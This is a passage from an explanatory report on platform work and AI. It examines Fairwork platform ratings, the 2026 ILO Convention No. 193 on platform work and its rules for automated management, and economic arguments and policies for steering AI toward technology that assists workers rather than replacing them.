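Fairwork (2025), a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, rates platforms from 0 to 10. It developed its five principles at a workshop at the ILO in 2018 and adapted them to online work two years later. Each principle is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second point only if it earns the first. The table shows how many of the 16 online platforms in the 2025 ratings earned each point.

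| Principle | First point | Platforms | Second point | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | Payment on time for all completed work | 7 | At least the local minimum wage for most workers | 4 |
| Fair conditions | Measures against insecurity and an oversupply of workers | 9 | Action on health and safety risks | 7 |
| Fair contracts | Clear terms and conditions | 7 | Contracts that match how people really work | 6 |
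| Fair management | A proper process for decisions such as closing an account | 8 | Equal treatment | 3 |
| Fair representation | Recognition of workers' organisations | 6 | Collective governance or bargaining | 0 |

The researchers read contracts and company policies, put questions to managers, and survey workers. For these ratings, they surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. They award a point only if they find clear evidence, and five colleagues from the wider project review the scores.

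ComeUp, Elharefa and Translated scored 8, and Creative Words and Terawork scored 7. Half of the platforms scored 2 or less, including some of the best known. Fiverr got 2, Upwork got 1, and Freelancer and Amazon Mechanical Turk got 0.

Unlike the Goal 8 indicators, these scores connect working conditions to a company that could improve them. But a score of 0 means only that the researchers found no evidence of fair conditions, which doesn't prove that conditions were bad. The rule about the second point can also hide differences between platforms. One that guarantees the minimum wage but sometimes pays late gets no points for pay, the same as one that neither guarantees the minimum wage nor pays on time.

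Scores can also rise faster than conditions improve. The score of Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 to 8 after it made 14 changes to its terms of service. Terawork, which earned the point for minimum wages, now lets workers report clients who offer less and penalises those clients. Both platforms improved their written rules, but a freelancer who badly needs the job may not report a client who underpays.

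Platforms made 56 changes between the 2023 and 2025 ratings, which Fairwork estimates will affect about two million workers. Fairwork's counts for the five principles add up to 443 changes, of which only 37 concern representation. Companies seem more willing to rewrite an appeals process than to share decisions with a union. They make all these changes voluntarily, so they can reverse them.

Ratings of local services show a similar divide. Fairwork (2026) assessed seven platforms in Germany and found that one stood out for legal minimum pay and social protection, while most of the others could not show that they met the basic standards. Food delivery there increasingly relies on subcontractors, so couriers often have no contract to consult and no one to appeal to.

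### Labelling data and moderating content

Much of the work behind AI is microwork, or tasks that take seconds or minutes, such as outlining a pedestrian in a photograph. Nobody knows how many people do it. Fairwork cites a World Bank estimate of 154 million to 435 million online workers of all kinds.

Piece rates make platform work look better paid than it is. Suppose a labeller gets 5 cents an image and can label 120 images an hour, which comes to $6. If she spends a quarter of each hour looking for tasks, she labels only 90. If the client then rejects a tenth of those without paying, she earns $4.05 for the hour.

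Fairwork (2023) gave microwork platforms serving AI companies some of its lowest scores. Two years later, Appen scored 3, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1, and Microworkers and Amazon Mechanical Turk 0. Remotasks earned both its points for working conditions and none for pay. Of the five, only Clickworker had a system that convinced the researchers that workers were paid for all completed work.

Content moderators, who check whether posts and videos break a site's rules, may have to look at violent or distressing material. Hiriyur (2026) points out in *Why ILO’s New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion* that many people do data work at home. A moderator with children may therefore have to watch such material in a room the children use.

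Fairwork rates platforms but not their clients. An AI developer can therefore buy its data labels from a platform that scored 0 without receiving a score itself, even though it may have more influence over the piece rate than the platform's managers.

### Freelancers in Kenya

Writers, programmers and other online freelancers usually do longer and more skilled tasks. In *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 experienced freelancers in Kenya between January and July 2024 and interviewed 20 of them. The questionnaire covered nine of the eleven elements in the ILO's framework for measuring decent work. Most answers were on a scale from 0 to 4, where a higher score meant more of the condition in question.

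| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Inclusion and non-discrimination | 3.08 |
| Well-being and safety | 3.07 |
| Satisfaction with work–life balance | 2.93 |
| Developing and using skills | 2.60 |
| Consistent income | 1.30 |
| Protection under platform policies | 1.12 |
| A say in platform decisions | 1.07 |

The freelancers did an average of 38.8 hours of paid work a week and 19.7 hours of unpaid work, such as looking for jobs and writing proposals. At $10 for each paid hour, those averages come to $6.63 for each hour worked. Some people with very long unpaid hours raise the unpaid average. Someone with the median figures, 39 paid hours and 10 unpaid, would earn about $7.96 an hour. The freelancers spent another 16.4 hours a week on unpaid training, so their fairly good score for skills is partly a result of training they did in their own time.

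Latif mainly argues that a good score doesn't show who produces a condition or whether it will last. Inclusion had the highest average score, but some interviewees achieved it by learning to avoid clients who seemed prejudiced. One of them, Elijah, said that better jobs would appear if he kept the same profile and ratings but changed his location to the United States. A freelancer with plenty of offers can turn down a rude client and one who is behind on rent may have to accept him, yet both might give the same score in a good month.

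Stability scored 2.81. Freelancers build stability through ratings and repeat clients, and a platform can end it by restricting access from their region. Theo had no work one December and too much in January, when several clients accepted his proposals at once.

Many interviewees nonetheless preferred platforms to the jobs they could get locally. Clara described office work that paid 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month for ten-hour days, when her rent was 25,000. Several wanted higher pay more than formal benefits, which they considered unreliable. The freelancers surveyed saved about a quarter of their platform income on average. Latif doesn't take this to mean benefits are unimportant, because people who compare platforms with bad alternatives may be satisfied with poor conditions. Latif therefore keeps decent work as a minimum and adds the capability approach, which focuses on what people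 are really able to do and be.

The results on voice are more awkward for unions. Few of the freelancers had taken part in collective action, and one said he was not looking for it. They organised mainly to share skills and job leads. Latif suggests that some freelancers may see stronger regulation as a risk, because better standards could attract competitors with more resources.

The sample is too small and too selective to represent Kenyan platform workers in general. Latif recruited volunteers, most of them from the Nairobi area, and 81% had a degree. All had at least a year's experience, so the sample leaves out people who quickly gave up freelancing, who probably had worse experiences. We also can't infer much from the scores about data labellers, whose work is shorter and easier to replace. AI has also become much better at writing and coding since the interviews, which may have reduced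 demand for some of these freelancers.

### Who Convention No. 193 covers

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, No. 193, the first binding international standard specifically on platform work. States that ratify it must bring their law into line with it, whereas platforms can ignore a low score. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) reproduces and analyses the convention's main articles. De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, drafted a model convention for the International Trade Union Confederation and assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and he tends to read the text in workers' favour.

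Article 1 of the Convention defines a digital labour platform as an entity that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. The work may take place online or in a particular location, so the Convention covers data labelling and content moderation as well as delivery. It applies to workers of any employment status, in the formal and informal economy. The definitions also include intermediaries, such as the subcontractors that supply couriers in Germany.

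This scope is broad for platforms but leaves out most other workplaces with algorithmic management. The Manila call centre that scores its agents' tone and a warehouse where software sets the pace are not platforms. A labeller employed by an outsourcing firm might also fall outside the definition if a supervisor assigns her tasks.

### Status, pay and social security

Under Article 9, governments must ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, "guided mainly by the facts relating to the performance of work". A contract that calls a courier self-employed is therefore not decisive if the app sets his prices and working methods. The Convention doesn't presume that anyone is an employee and allows for genuine self-employment, so Le Poidevin overstated its effect when she reported for Reuters that platforms could "no longer classify workers as independent contractors" and sidestep their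 obligations.

Status matters because some of the protections depend on it.

| Protection | Employees | Self-employed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Union rights, non-discrimination, freedom from forced and child labour (Article 3) | Yes | Yes |
| Prevention of accidents and disease (Article 4) | Yes | Yes, but measures may differ |
| Payment on time and in full (Article 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum wage, where one exists (Article 10) | Yes | Governments must only consider it |
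| Social security (Article 12) | Same terms as other employees | Same terms as other self-employed people |
| Information about automated systems (Article 13) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review of automated decisions (Article 15) | Yes | Yes, but governments may take status into account |

The Goal 8 indicator on injuries leaves out occupational diseases, such as damage to a labeller's wrists, but Article 4 of the Convention covers them.

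Misclassifying an employee as self-employed can greatly reduce his pay. Suppose the minimum wage is $8 an hour and a courier receives $10 an hour, including $2 in tips, but spends $3 an hour on fuel and repairs. He keeps $7 if he is self-employed, but would keep the full $10 as an employee in a country where employers reimburse such expenses. Misclassification therefore costs him $3 an hour, not counting any sick pay. The problem also exists in rich countries. Le Poidevin cites a Human Rights Watch survey in which American platform workers earned a median of $5.12 an hour after expenses, about 30% below the federal minimum wage.

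Article 12 has a similar weakness. If self-employed people in a country have no sick pay, a self-employed courier there can have none either, and the government still complies.

### Rules for automated systems

Articles 13 to 15 are the first provisions on algorithmic management in a binding international labour standard. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, about any automated system that monitors them, evaluates them or generates decisions about their work. Platforms must also explain how far the system affects working conditions or access to work. Workers' representatives have a right to the same information.

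Workers had asked for more disclosure than the final article requires. According to Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, an account by a participant from the public service unions, negotiators in 2025 considered a proposal to give workers and their representatives access to source code. American employers objected so strongly that they urged their government to stay in the ILO to oppose it. The final article doesn't require platforms to reveal source code or the exact weight of each factor. A platform could probably comply by telling couriers that their acceptance rate affects which orders they get, without saying how much.

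Article 14 requires governments to ensure "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work. These rights include safety, so a government could act against a bonus scheme that rewards couriers for speeding. De Stefano reads this as "decent work by design", by analogy with privacy by design, and argues that platforms must build labour rights into a system from the start. This reading is attractive, but the article contains no design requirements, and a government could interpret it much more narrowly.

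Under Article 15, workers can ask for two things:

- a written explanation of any significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work;
- a review, "as appropriate", of a decision to withhold money, suspend or deactivate an account, or end the working relationship.

Governments must also ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in both. De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse a decision, because running the same program again would not be a real review. The text doesn't spell this out, so a lenient government might accept having an employee approve 300 automated decisions an hour.

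The right to an explanation appears to cover more decisions than the right to a review. If the Nairobi labeller's platform closes her account because she logged in from her cousin's laptop, she can ask for both. If it sends her half as many tasks as before, she can still ask for an explanation, but nothing in Article 15 clearly entitles her to a review. De Stefano argues that "suspension" elsewhere in the Convention can include hiding a worker from clients or blocking access to tasks, though courts may not agree.

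Negotiating records will be less useful than usual for interpreting unclear parts of the treaty, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed on Articles 14 and 15 in private. The conference also ran out of time to finish an accompanying recommendation, a non-binding text that would have given governments more detailed guidance.

### The vote and the wait for ratification

The conference adopted the Convention by 406 votes to 8. De Stefano, Le Poidevin and Human Rights Watch all report 36 abstentions, while *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu of the employers' law firm Littler, reports 38. It also reports that eight countries voted against, but the votes were cast by individual delegates of governments, employers and workers. *New Zealand woefully out of step with new global standard*, a statement from New Zealand's trade union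 federation, NZCTU, names the United States and New Zealand as the only governments that voted no.

The United Kingdom and India were among the governments that abstained. Le Poidevin lists Germany as voting in favour, but RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and the wider solidarity economy, lists it as abstaining.

The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, argued that overly rigid rules for a fast-changing sector would hinder innovation and harm the workers they were meant to help. Rules can have that effect, and some of Latif's freelancers might share the concern. But the Convention sets no wage and leaves most details to national law. The US Council for International Business, which represented American employers, called it "a great achievement" that existing national classification laws could remain. A text that leaves those laws in place seems unlikely to be as rigid as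 Riboni suggested.

The Convention will come into force 12 months after two governments have ratified it, and it will bind only the countries that ratify. No government appears to have done so yet. In Mauritius, union leaders met the labour minister in September 2026 to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*, a report from the global federation of building workers' unions. Even if two governments ratified in January 2027, the Convention would not bind any country until January 2028, less than three years before the deadline for the goals.

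Governments then have to enforce the Convention. The ILO can't fine a state or a company, but its members can submit complaints that lead to investigations and put pressure on a government. Workers may be able to take a platform to court once their country has written the Convention into national law.

Even a strong national law may get little use if unions have nobody who can interpret the information it entitles them to. Spain's Riders' Law goes further than Article 13 by requiring employers to tell workers' representatives about the parameters and rules behind their algorithms. But the Bot Populi article acknowledges that neither the unions nor the labour inspectorate has the expertise to make full use of the law.

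### Criticism from the workers' side

In *Recognition Without Justice*, Nirmal Gorana, who coordinates an Indian union of platform workers, rejects the claim that the Convention is a victory. Gorana objects that the Convention allows governments to exclude certain categories of platforms or workers, guarantees no living wage, and ties social security to the classification that companies have used to avoid responsibility. Before the vote, WIEGO (2026), a network that supports women in informal employment, had asked for a convention that covered all platform workers, including the self-employed, and committed to gender equality throughout.

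Negotiators met most of the first demand. De Stefano notes that occupational safety has sometimes been more closely linked to employment relationships, and he considers its extension to all platform workers a major advance. The Convention also protects self-employed couriers from harassment and discriminatory deactivation, and governments must at least consider a minimum wage for them. Because ILO conventions set minimum standards, countries can give self-employed workers more protection.

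This defence is convincing on safety and deactivation but weaker on pay, because a duty to consider a minimum wage does not require setting one. If a platform redesigns its contracts so that couriers really can set their own prices and working methods, it may legitimately put them outside the wage rules, even though competition keeps their earnings low. Gorana's objections are strongest for workers whom a court would find genuinely self-employed, which could include many online freelancers.

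Critics gained less on gender. Hiriyur, a workers' delegate affiliated with WIEGO, writes that the text largely omits specific protection for women and marginalised gender groups. Debates about platforms often focus on driving and delivery, where workers are mostly men, whereas many women work in private homes as cleaners or beauticians. Article 6 requires protection against harassment by clients, which matters a great deal to people who work in strangers' homes. It doesn't address unpaid care, which limits the hours women can offer. An app that favours workers who are available every evening might count as discriminatory under Articles 3 and 14, but a woman would have to prove this case by case.

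Online workers have a further problem, because the client, the platform and the worker may be in three different countries. Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" apply, taking contracts into account. If the Nairobi labeller's contract sends all disputes to a court in California, a claim for $40 in withheld pay is worthless in practice. De Stefano argues that such a clause would conflict with Article 21, which requires easy access to fair and effective ways of resolving disputes. Kenya could solve this by giving its own courts jurisdiction, but only if it could also collect the money from a company with no assets there.

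### What the goals contributed

The Convention and Goal 8 both use the phrase "decent work", but the Convention doesn't cite the goals. It is based on the ILO's own standards and procedures. De Stefano wrote the organisation's first paper on platform work in 2016, the ILO's Governing Body put the subject on the conference agenda in 2023, and two rounds of negotiations followed. Fairwork's principles also came out of a meeting at the ILO. Somavia had defined decent work to include people without regular contracts in 1999, sixteen years before governments adopted the goals.

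The goals may still have helped. Target 8.8 commits governments to protecting people in precarious employment, and a labour ministry that wanted a convention could have used this commitment to persuade a reluctant finance ministry. Goal 8 also made decent work a concern of the whole UN instead of one agency. But the main accounts of the negotiations give the credit to unions, rights groups and sympathetic governments, and the United States and New Zealand voted no although both had adopted the goals in 2015. Showing that the goals played a larger role would require evidence from the negotiations, such as a government citing Goal 8 as its reason for changing its position.

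The Convention could contribute to the goals through correct classification, which would bring more workers into formal employment (target 8.3), and through union rights and safety, which fall under target 8.8. The indicators would reflect only some of this. If a Kenyan court ruled that the labeller was an employee, she could be included in the statistics on hourly earnings. If she remained self-employed but started getting paid on time and received an explanation when she stopped receiving tasks, none of the seven main indicators for Goal 8 would change.

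## Who can steer technology with the goals, and whether it works

Convention No. 193 restricts how platforms may use software on workers once they have it. Steering technology begins earlier, when developers decide what to build and employers decide what to buy. Anyone who wants to change those decisions needs a reason to think the market leads to the wrong ones, and a way to influence the developers and employers who make them. The reasons come from economics, and the goals matter mainly as a guide to using that influence.

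### Why firms may replace too many workers

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) compares the technology that competitive firms choose with the one a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would choose. If the planner can redistribute money at no cost, she chooses the same technology as the firms, the one that produces the most, and then shares out the proceeds. If she can't redistribute money, she may do better to choose a technology that produces less but leads to higher wages.

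Imagine a small economy that can use AI in either of two ways:

| | AI replaces workers | AI assists workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | $110 million | $105 million |
| Workers' income | $50 million | $65 million |
| Owners' income | $60 million | $40 million |

Firms choose replacement because output is $5 million higher than with assistance. A government with a perfect tax system could then move $15 million from owners to workers. Compared with assistance, workers would have the same $65 million, and owners would have $45 million, or $5 million more.

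In practice, taxes and benefits cost money to run, and people put effort into avoiding tax. If only 60 cents of each dollar reached the workers, the government would have to take $25 million, leaving the owners with $35 million. Assistance would then be better for the owners too. In this example, that is true whenever less than 75 cents of each dollar reaches the workers.

In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient. The argument for steering is therefore strongest for poor countries, where informal workers rarely have unemployment insurance. But those countries have little influence over AI, because companies and governments in richer countries largely decide how it develops.

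The model also gives a rule for how far to go. Let $A$ be the technology, $y_i$ what person $i$ earns, $u_i'$ what one more dollar is worth to that person, and $\theta_i$ the weight the planner gives them. She should adjust the technology until

$$\sum_i \theta_i\,u_i'\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial A}=0$$

Firms look only at total output. If a change brings an owner $100 and costs a cleaner $60, output rises by $40, so the firm goes ahead. A planner who thinks a dollar is worth twice as much to the cleaner as to the owner counts a gain of 100 and a loss of 120, and rejects the change.

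Korinek and Stiglitz also show that when workers have bargaining power, firms will choose technology that makes those workers easier to replace, even if it produces less. Suppose a team makes goods worth $10 million a year and earns $6 million, because nobody else knows how to run the machines. New software would let temporary staff run them for $4 million, but output would fall to $9.5 million. Profit would rise from $4 million to $5.5 million, ignoring other costs, so the owners would buy the software even though it makes the economy poorer.

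Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that firms aim automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. They also see a bias toward automation among developers. Leading AI companies already sell automation software, so tools that assist workers might compete with their own products, and start-ups tend to build what the large companies want to buy. Many AI researchers also regard a machine that outperforms people at everything as the field's highest aim. All this is plausible, but the economists admit they have only anecdotal evidence of how little investment goes into tools that help workers.

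*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds a cost that firms ignore. People who lose their jobs spend less, and the firm that dismissed them bears only part of the lost sales. In the paper, the resulting distortion grows with the number of firms, $N$, in proportion to $1-1/N$. With ten equal firms, each would bear a tenth of the loss it causes and ignore the rest, so all ten would automate more than is good even for their own profits. The effect would be small if displaced workers soon found jobs that paid as well.

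### Which tools help workers

A government that accepts this argument still has to work out which tools help workers. Acemoglu and his co-authors imagine three tools for American aircraft mechanics, who train for federal exams and have median pay of $79,000. The first guides untrained people through each repair, so the mechanics' training loses its value and their pay falls. The second suggests tests to trained mechanics and fills in their paperwork, which lets them take on rarer faults but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, and no worker loses because hardly anyone does that work yet.

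According to Acemoglu and colleagues, only technology that creates new tasks, like the spacecraft tool, is unambiguously good for workers. They say automation does not meet that standard, and that the effects are ambiguous when a technology makes workers or machines better at what they already do, or lets less expert people do expert work.

Some useful tools are much simpler. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers with impaired hearing, turning text into speech and speech into text. These couriers used to get worse reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and they later outperformed their hearing colleagues.

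The categories are harder to apply than these examples make them look. Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) contrast Google Maps, which has helped millions of people earn a living as drivers, with Waymo's driverless cars, which could put millions out of work. But a map app also removes the advantage of taxi drivers who spent years learning the city, and its effect is ambiguous by the test that Acemoglu and colleagues use. Two groups of economists who both favour steering would therefore label the same app differently.

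In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans objects to the whole exercise on these grounds. He points out that education also lets less expert people do expert work. Universal schooling took away the premium earned by the few who could already read and write, and nobody concludes that it was bad for workers. He thinks economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. He finds only a loose connection between the market failures in the paper he criticizes and the policies it recommends.

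Gans is right that it is hard to predict how a technology will affect workers. Making workers more productive, for example, does not always raise their pay. If AI lets an accountant prepare twice as many tax returns but customers want only 10% more of them, the firm needs 45% fewer accountants. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when production needs labour and machines together, a planner who wants higher wages should improve the machines, because labour then becomes the scarcer input. Gans is less convincing on market failure, since a firm that buys worse software to weaken its staff is a fairly clear example of one.

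There is good evidence that governments can change the direction of innovation without predicting inventions. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and his co-authors studied car industry patents across 80 countries over several decades. Firms that faced higher tax-inclusive fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion engine technology. Firms also tended to stick with the kind of technology they had worked on before, which is a reason for governments to act early.

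The comparison with AI is limited. A litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon whoever burns it, so a government can tax the harm directly. It has no similar way to measure how much a program replaces workers, because the same program may assist staff in one office and replace them in another. *Directed technological change* (2025), a history of the idea, also discusses political and moral limits.

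Steering technology may be useful only for a time. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that its benefits increase as technology devalues labour, then decline beyond a critical point, after which governments should rely more on redistribution. The emphasis would then move from target 8.5, on jobs, to target 10.4, on taxes, wages and social protection. Acemoglu and his co-authors doubt that AI is near that point. They expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement for workers, because automation has to be almost flawless. That argument weakens as AI systems complete longer tasks without help.

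### What governments can do

Public research money can influence what developers work on, even though developers spend far more. The US government invested close to $3 billion a year in AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to make a difference. The largest American technology companies will spend about $770 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to a projection in the UN scientific panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), though much of that pays for data centres rather than research.

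A small grant can still change what researchers compete over. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) draws attention to publication norms, leaderboards and the design of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A benchmark that scores a nurse and an AI system together rewards different designs from one that scores the system alone. Some combinations do worse than the person or the AI alone, so combining them well is a real research problem.

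In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek proposes that applicants for public research money assess how their inventions might affect different types of worker. The assessment could use the goals' targets as headings, with jobs under 8.5, women's prospects under 5.5 and the distribution of gains under 10.4. Applicants would soon learn to write reassuring answers, so the funder would need reviewers who know something about the affected occupation.

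Governments have more power as buyers, especially in health care and education. American public insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023. In 2009, Congress offered hospitals money to adopt electronic records and set penalties for those that didn't. The share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% within a decade. This shows that a government can get a technology adopted, but not that it can pick one that is good for staff.

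Target 12.7 covers sustainable public procurement. A hospital authority could use it to justify buying only diagnostic software that nurses can overrule without a penalty, and cite target 8.8 as the reason. The goals themselves don't bind companies, but once that condition is in the contract, the supplier is obliged to the hospital to meet it.

Taxes affect every employer. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US tax code burdens firms that hire people much more than firms that invest in software to automate the work. For example, an employer might pay a clerk $50,000 and owe another $10,000 in tax on her salary. If untaxed software does the same job for $55,000, the employer saves $5,000 by replacing her, even though the software costs $5,000 more than her salary. Taxing both equally would remove that incentive. It would also avoid Gans's objection, because officials wouldn't have to decide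 which programs are good for workers.

Some economists would go further and tax automation. In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap*, only this tax fully corrects for the lost spending, and a tax on capital income does not reduce excessive automation. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes the best policy once office workers start considering manual jobs, which could happen soon.

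There is little experience with taxing automation. South Korea's so-called robot tax was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. According to the same review, scholars have not systematically matched taxes to the different harms AI might do or to the aims of policy. The goals could help a little. Target 10.4 mentions fiscal policy, so a finance ministry that taxes labour heavily and software lightly has reason to explain that choice in its next national review.

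A national AI strategy is the natural place to bring these measures together. A government serious about Goal 8 would specify in it which ministry can block the purchase of a harmful system and what budget that ministry has for testing alternatives, because a general statement of support is easy to write and commits nobody to act.

### What the United Nations has done

The UN can't tax software or buy much of it, so it works through declarations, research and meetings. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments made closing digital divides and speeding up progress on the goals their first objective. They also committed to creating a scientific panel on AI, as the news site Onmanorama (2026) reports. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025, with 40 scientists and other experts from every region.

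The Doha Political Declaration followed in November 2025, at the Second World Summit for Social Development. In it, governments renewed their commitment to full employment and decent work, ending poverty and promoting social integration. Neither text is legally binding or compels a company to change a product. A labour ministry can still quote both as recent commitments in an argument with a technology ministry.

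The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the following week. The UN's page for the report lists seven subjects and places work under one of them, economic implications. The panel's main message on that subject is that AI raises productivity only if firms also invest in skills and data and reorganise their work. The panel explains the delay in these gains with the "productivity J-curve", the idea that firms must build up these less visible assets before their output rises.

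The panel says that "who captures the surplus and what happens to labour" remains unresolved. It also warns that the evidence comes disproportionately from advanced economies, large firms and formal work. Both statements are accurate, but they don't give governments a direction in which to steer technology.

The panel does describe governments' dilemma well. They need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. This is especially true of steering technology, because developers build on what they already have. If governments waited until payroll data settled the argument about young workers, they would be trying to redirect an established industry. The panel's next annual report is due to inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. It would be more useful for steering technology if it compared tools and workplaces as well as countries.

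### What companies report

Companies have the most direct control over technology, and many already use the goals in their sustainability reports. In a separate 2021 article, Sætra proposed that companies report on AI in the same way. They would go through the goals, list good and bad effects at each of his three levels (micro, meso and macro), and trace how an effect on one goal spreads to others. He argues that existing reporting frameworks let companies leave out harmful effects they know about.

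Under his approach, the supplier of the Manila call centre's AI assistant could report that new recruits give good answers sooner. It would also have to report the possible job losses, both in Manila and at rival centres. But the supplier writes the report itself, and because the framework is voluntary, companies with a lot to hide are the least likely to adopt it.

In *An Evaluation Framework of Industry 4.0's Impact on SDGs*, Menichini and Strollo searched the 2022 sustainability reports of Apple, Samsung, Xiaomi and Sony for words related to AI. Three people then judged whether each sentence containing those words showed AI contributing to a disclosure in the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards, which many large companies follow. A disclosure is a specific item on which a company reports, such as how it prevents harm to workers' health. GRI's own guide links the disclosures to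 the goals, so every match links AI to one or more goals.

By this method, AI at the four companies contributed to every goal except 2, 6 and 17, and all four contributed to Goals 1, 3 and 8. About 31% of the sentences about AI in Apple's report and 37% of those in Sony's were relevant to the goals, compared with 16% and 21% in the other two companies' reports.

These results describe what companies write about AI, and nobody checked the sentences against conditions in a factory or an office. The coders looked for contributions, so the method could not record harm. One disclosure can be matched to several goals, so a single sentence can count several times. Menichini and Strollo report that AI's impact was 30.8% economic, 34.6% environmental and 34.6% social. Eight, nine and nine matches out of 26 would give those percentages, so they may rest on very few sentences.

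The method is better at showing what companies leave out. Apple reported nothing about AI and the environment. Only Xiaomi connected AI with a management practice, namely its policy commitments. An investor or a union could use such a comparison to ask the other three who decides how they use AI on their own staff, which their reports evidently didn't cover.

Selective reporting is easy because a company can tell the truth and still mislead. The claims firm whose monitoring software raised output by 15% could write that AI had "improved productivity in line with Goal 8". This would be true but would leave out the faster pace, the hourly ranking and the aching wrists. An auditor who checked only whether the statement was true would approve it. To catch the omission, a reporting rule would have to list the subjects every company must cover, even when the news is bad.

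### Assessing a system before it arrives

Workplace assessments are a way to check for harm before anyone buys a system. The best developed include one from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research institute, and one from the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The institute bases its assessment on its Good Work Charter, whose ten principles include autonomy, dignity and participation, and it wants workers involved from the start and after the launch.

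Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* start with a job impact assessment, in which an employer looks for signals of opportunity and risk. They list the factors that AI is known to affect. Some are economic, such as labour's share of revenue. Others, including job intensity, break time, privacy and autonomy, have no indicator under Goal 8.

Two principles make this assessment stricter than a count of targets. First, a benefit does not offset a risk, because the people who benefit are usually not the ones who bear the risk. The guidelines therefore reject the idea of a "net benefit". Second, when interests conflict, the people with the least say in the decision deserve the most consideration. The Partnership on AI also refuses to treat new informal jobs as compensation for lost formal ones, which fits target 8.3.

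The claims firm could have used such an assessment to decide whether to buy its software, which was expected to raise the average from 40 claims a day to 46. Supervisors would use the software, but the 500 claims handlers would have to work under it, so the handlers' views would carry the most weight. The firm should also consult people outside it, such as job applicants.

Say the firm earns $9 a claim, and a handler costs it $216 a day. The assessment might then look like this:

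| Factor | Expected effect | Target | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 15% more claims per person | 8.2 | None needed |
| Number of jobs | The same work would need 435 people, not 500 | 8.5 | No dismissals while the firm looks for new contracts |
| Labour's share of revenue | Down from 60% to 52% if pay stays the same | 10.4 | Raise pay in line with output |
| Intensity, stress and injuries | Less recovery time, strain on wrists | 8.8, Goal 3 | Limit the pace, stop the hourly ranking |
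| Privacy | A record of every keystroke | No clear match | Don't collect it |
| Freedom to organise | Managers could see who contacts the union | 8.8 | Exclude messages from monitoring |

Next, the firm ranks the risks by severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right, a test the guidelines take from the UN's principles on business and human rights. Damaged wrists and lasting stress rank near the top because money can't fully repair them. Lost pay affects just as many people, but the firm can repay it later. The ranking doesn't take the productivity gain into account.

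Managers and staff representatives might then agree on a pace of 43 claims a day and a pay rise of 7.5%, which would keep labour's share at 60%. The software would report delays for whole teams, and the supplier would disable keystroke counts and individual rankings. If the supplier refused, the firm would look for another product. The firm would survey staff about stress and workload before the change and six months after it, and staff representatives could insist on returning to the old system if the results were bad.

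The firm would get half the productivity gain it hoped for, but it would have steered the technology by changing a product's design. If twenty customers made the same demand, a developer would probably change the standard version.

The goals contributed something to this assessment, because a manager who judges software by speed and cost might never have considered labour's share of revenue. But they gave no definite guidance on privacy, and the decisive items, the ranking and the pace, came from the Partnership on AI's list of factors. Nothing obliges the firm to carry out the assessment either. The guidelines describe their analysis as "not prescriptive", so the firm could complete it conscientiously and still buy the original program.

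### Whether the goals change behaviour

In *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (*Nature Sustainability*, 2022), Biermann and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out what difference the goals make. They assessed over 3,000 studies for effects on how people talk about development, on laws and policies, and on institutions. They found mostly changes in language. Governments, cities and companies refer to the goals in their plans and speeches, but the goals have rarely led to new laws or changes in spending.

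That finding covers all 17 goals, and the studies predate the spread of generative AI at work. The goals may still have influenced particular employers. Effects on legislation may also take longer than six or seven years to appear, and it is hard to attribute a law to any one pressure on a government. Still, if the goals had redirected budgets on any scale, such a large body of research should have found more examples.

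The evidence on AI and work looks similar. UN declarations repeat the commitment to decent work, and electronics companies connect their AI products with Goal 8. The stronger measures rely on money or law instead. Hospitals adopted electronic records because of financial incentives and penalties, and car makers changed their research when fuel became expensive. Platforms in countries that ratify Convention No. 193 will be legally required to explain their decisions.

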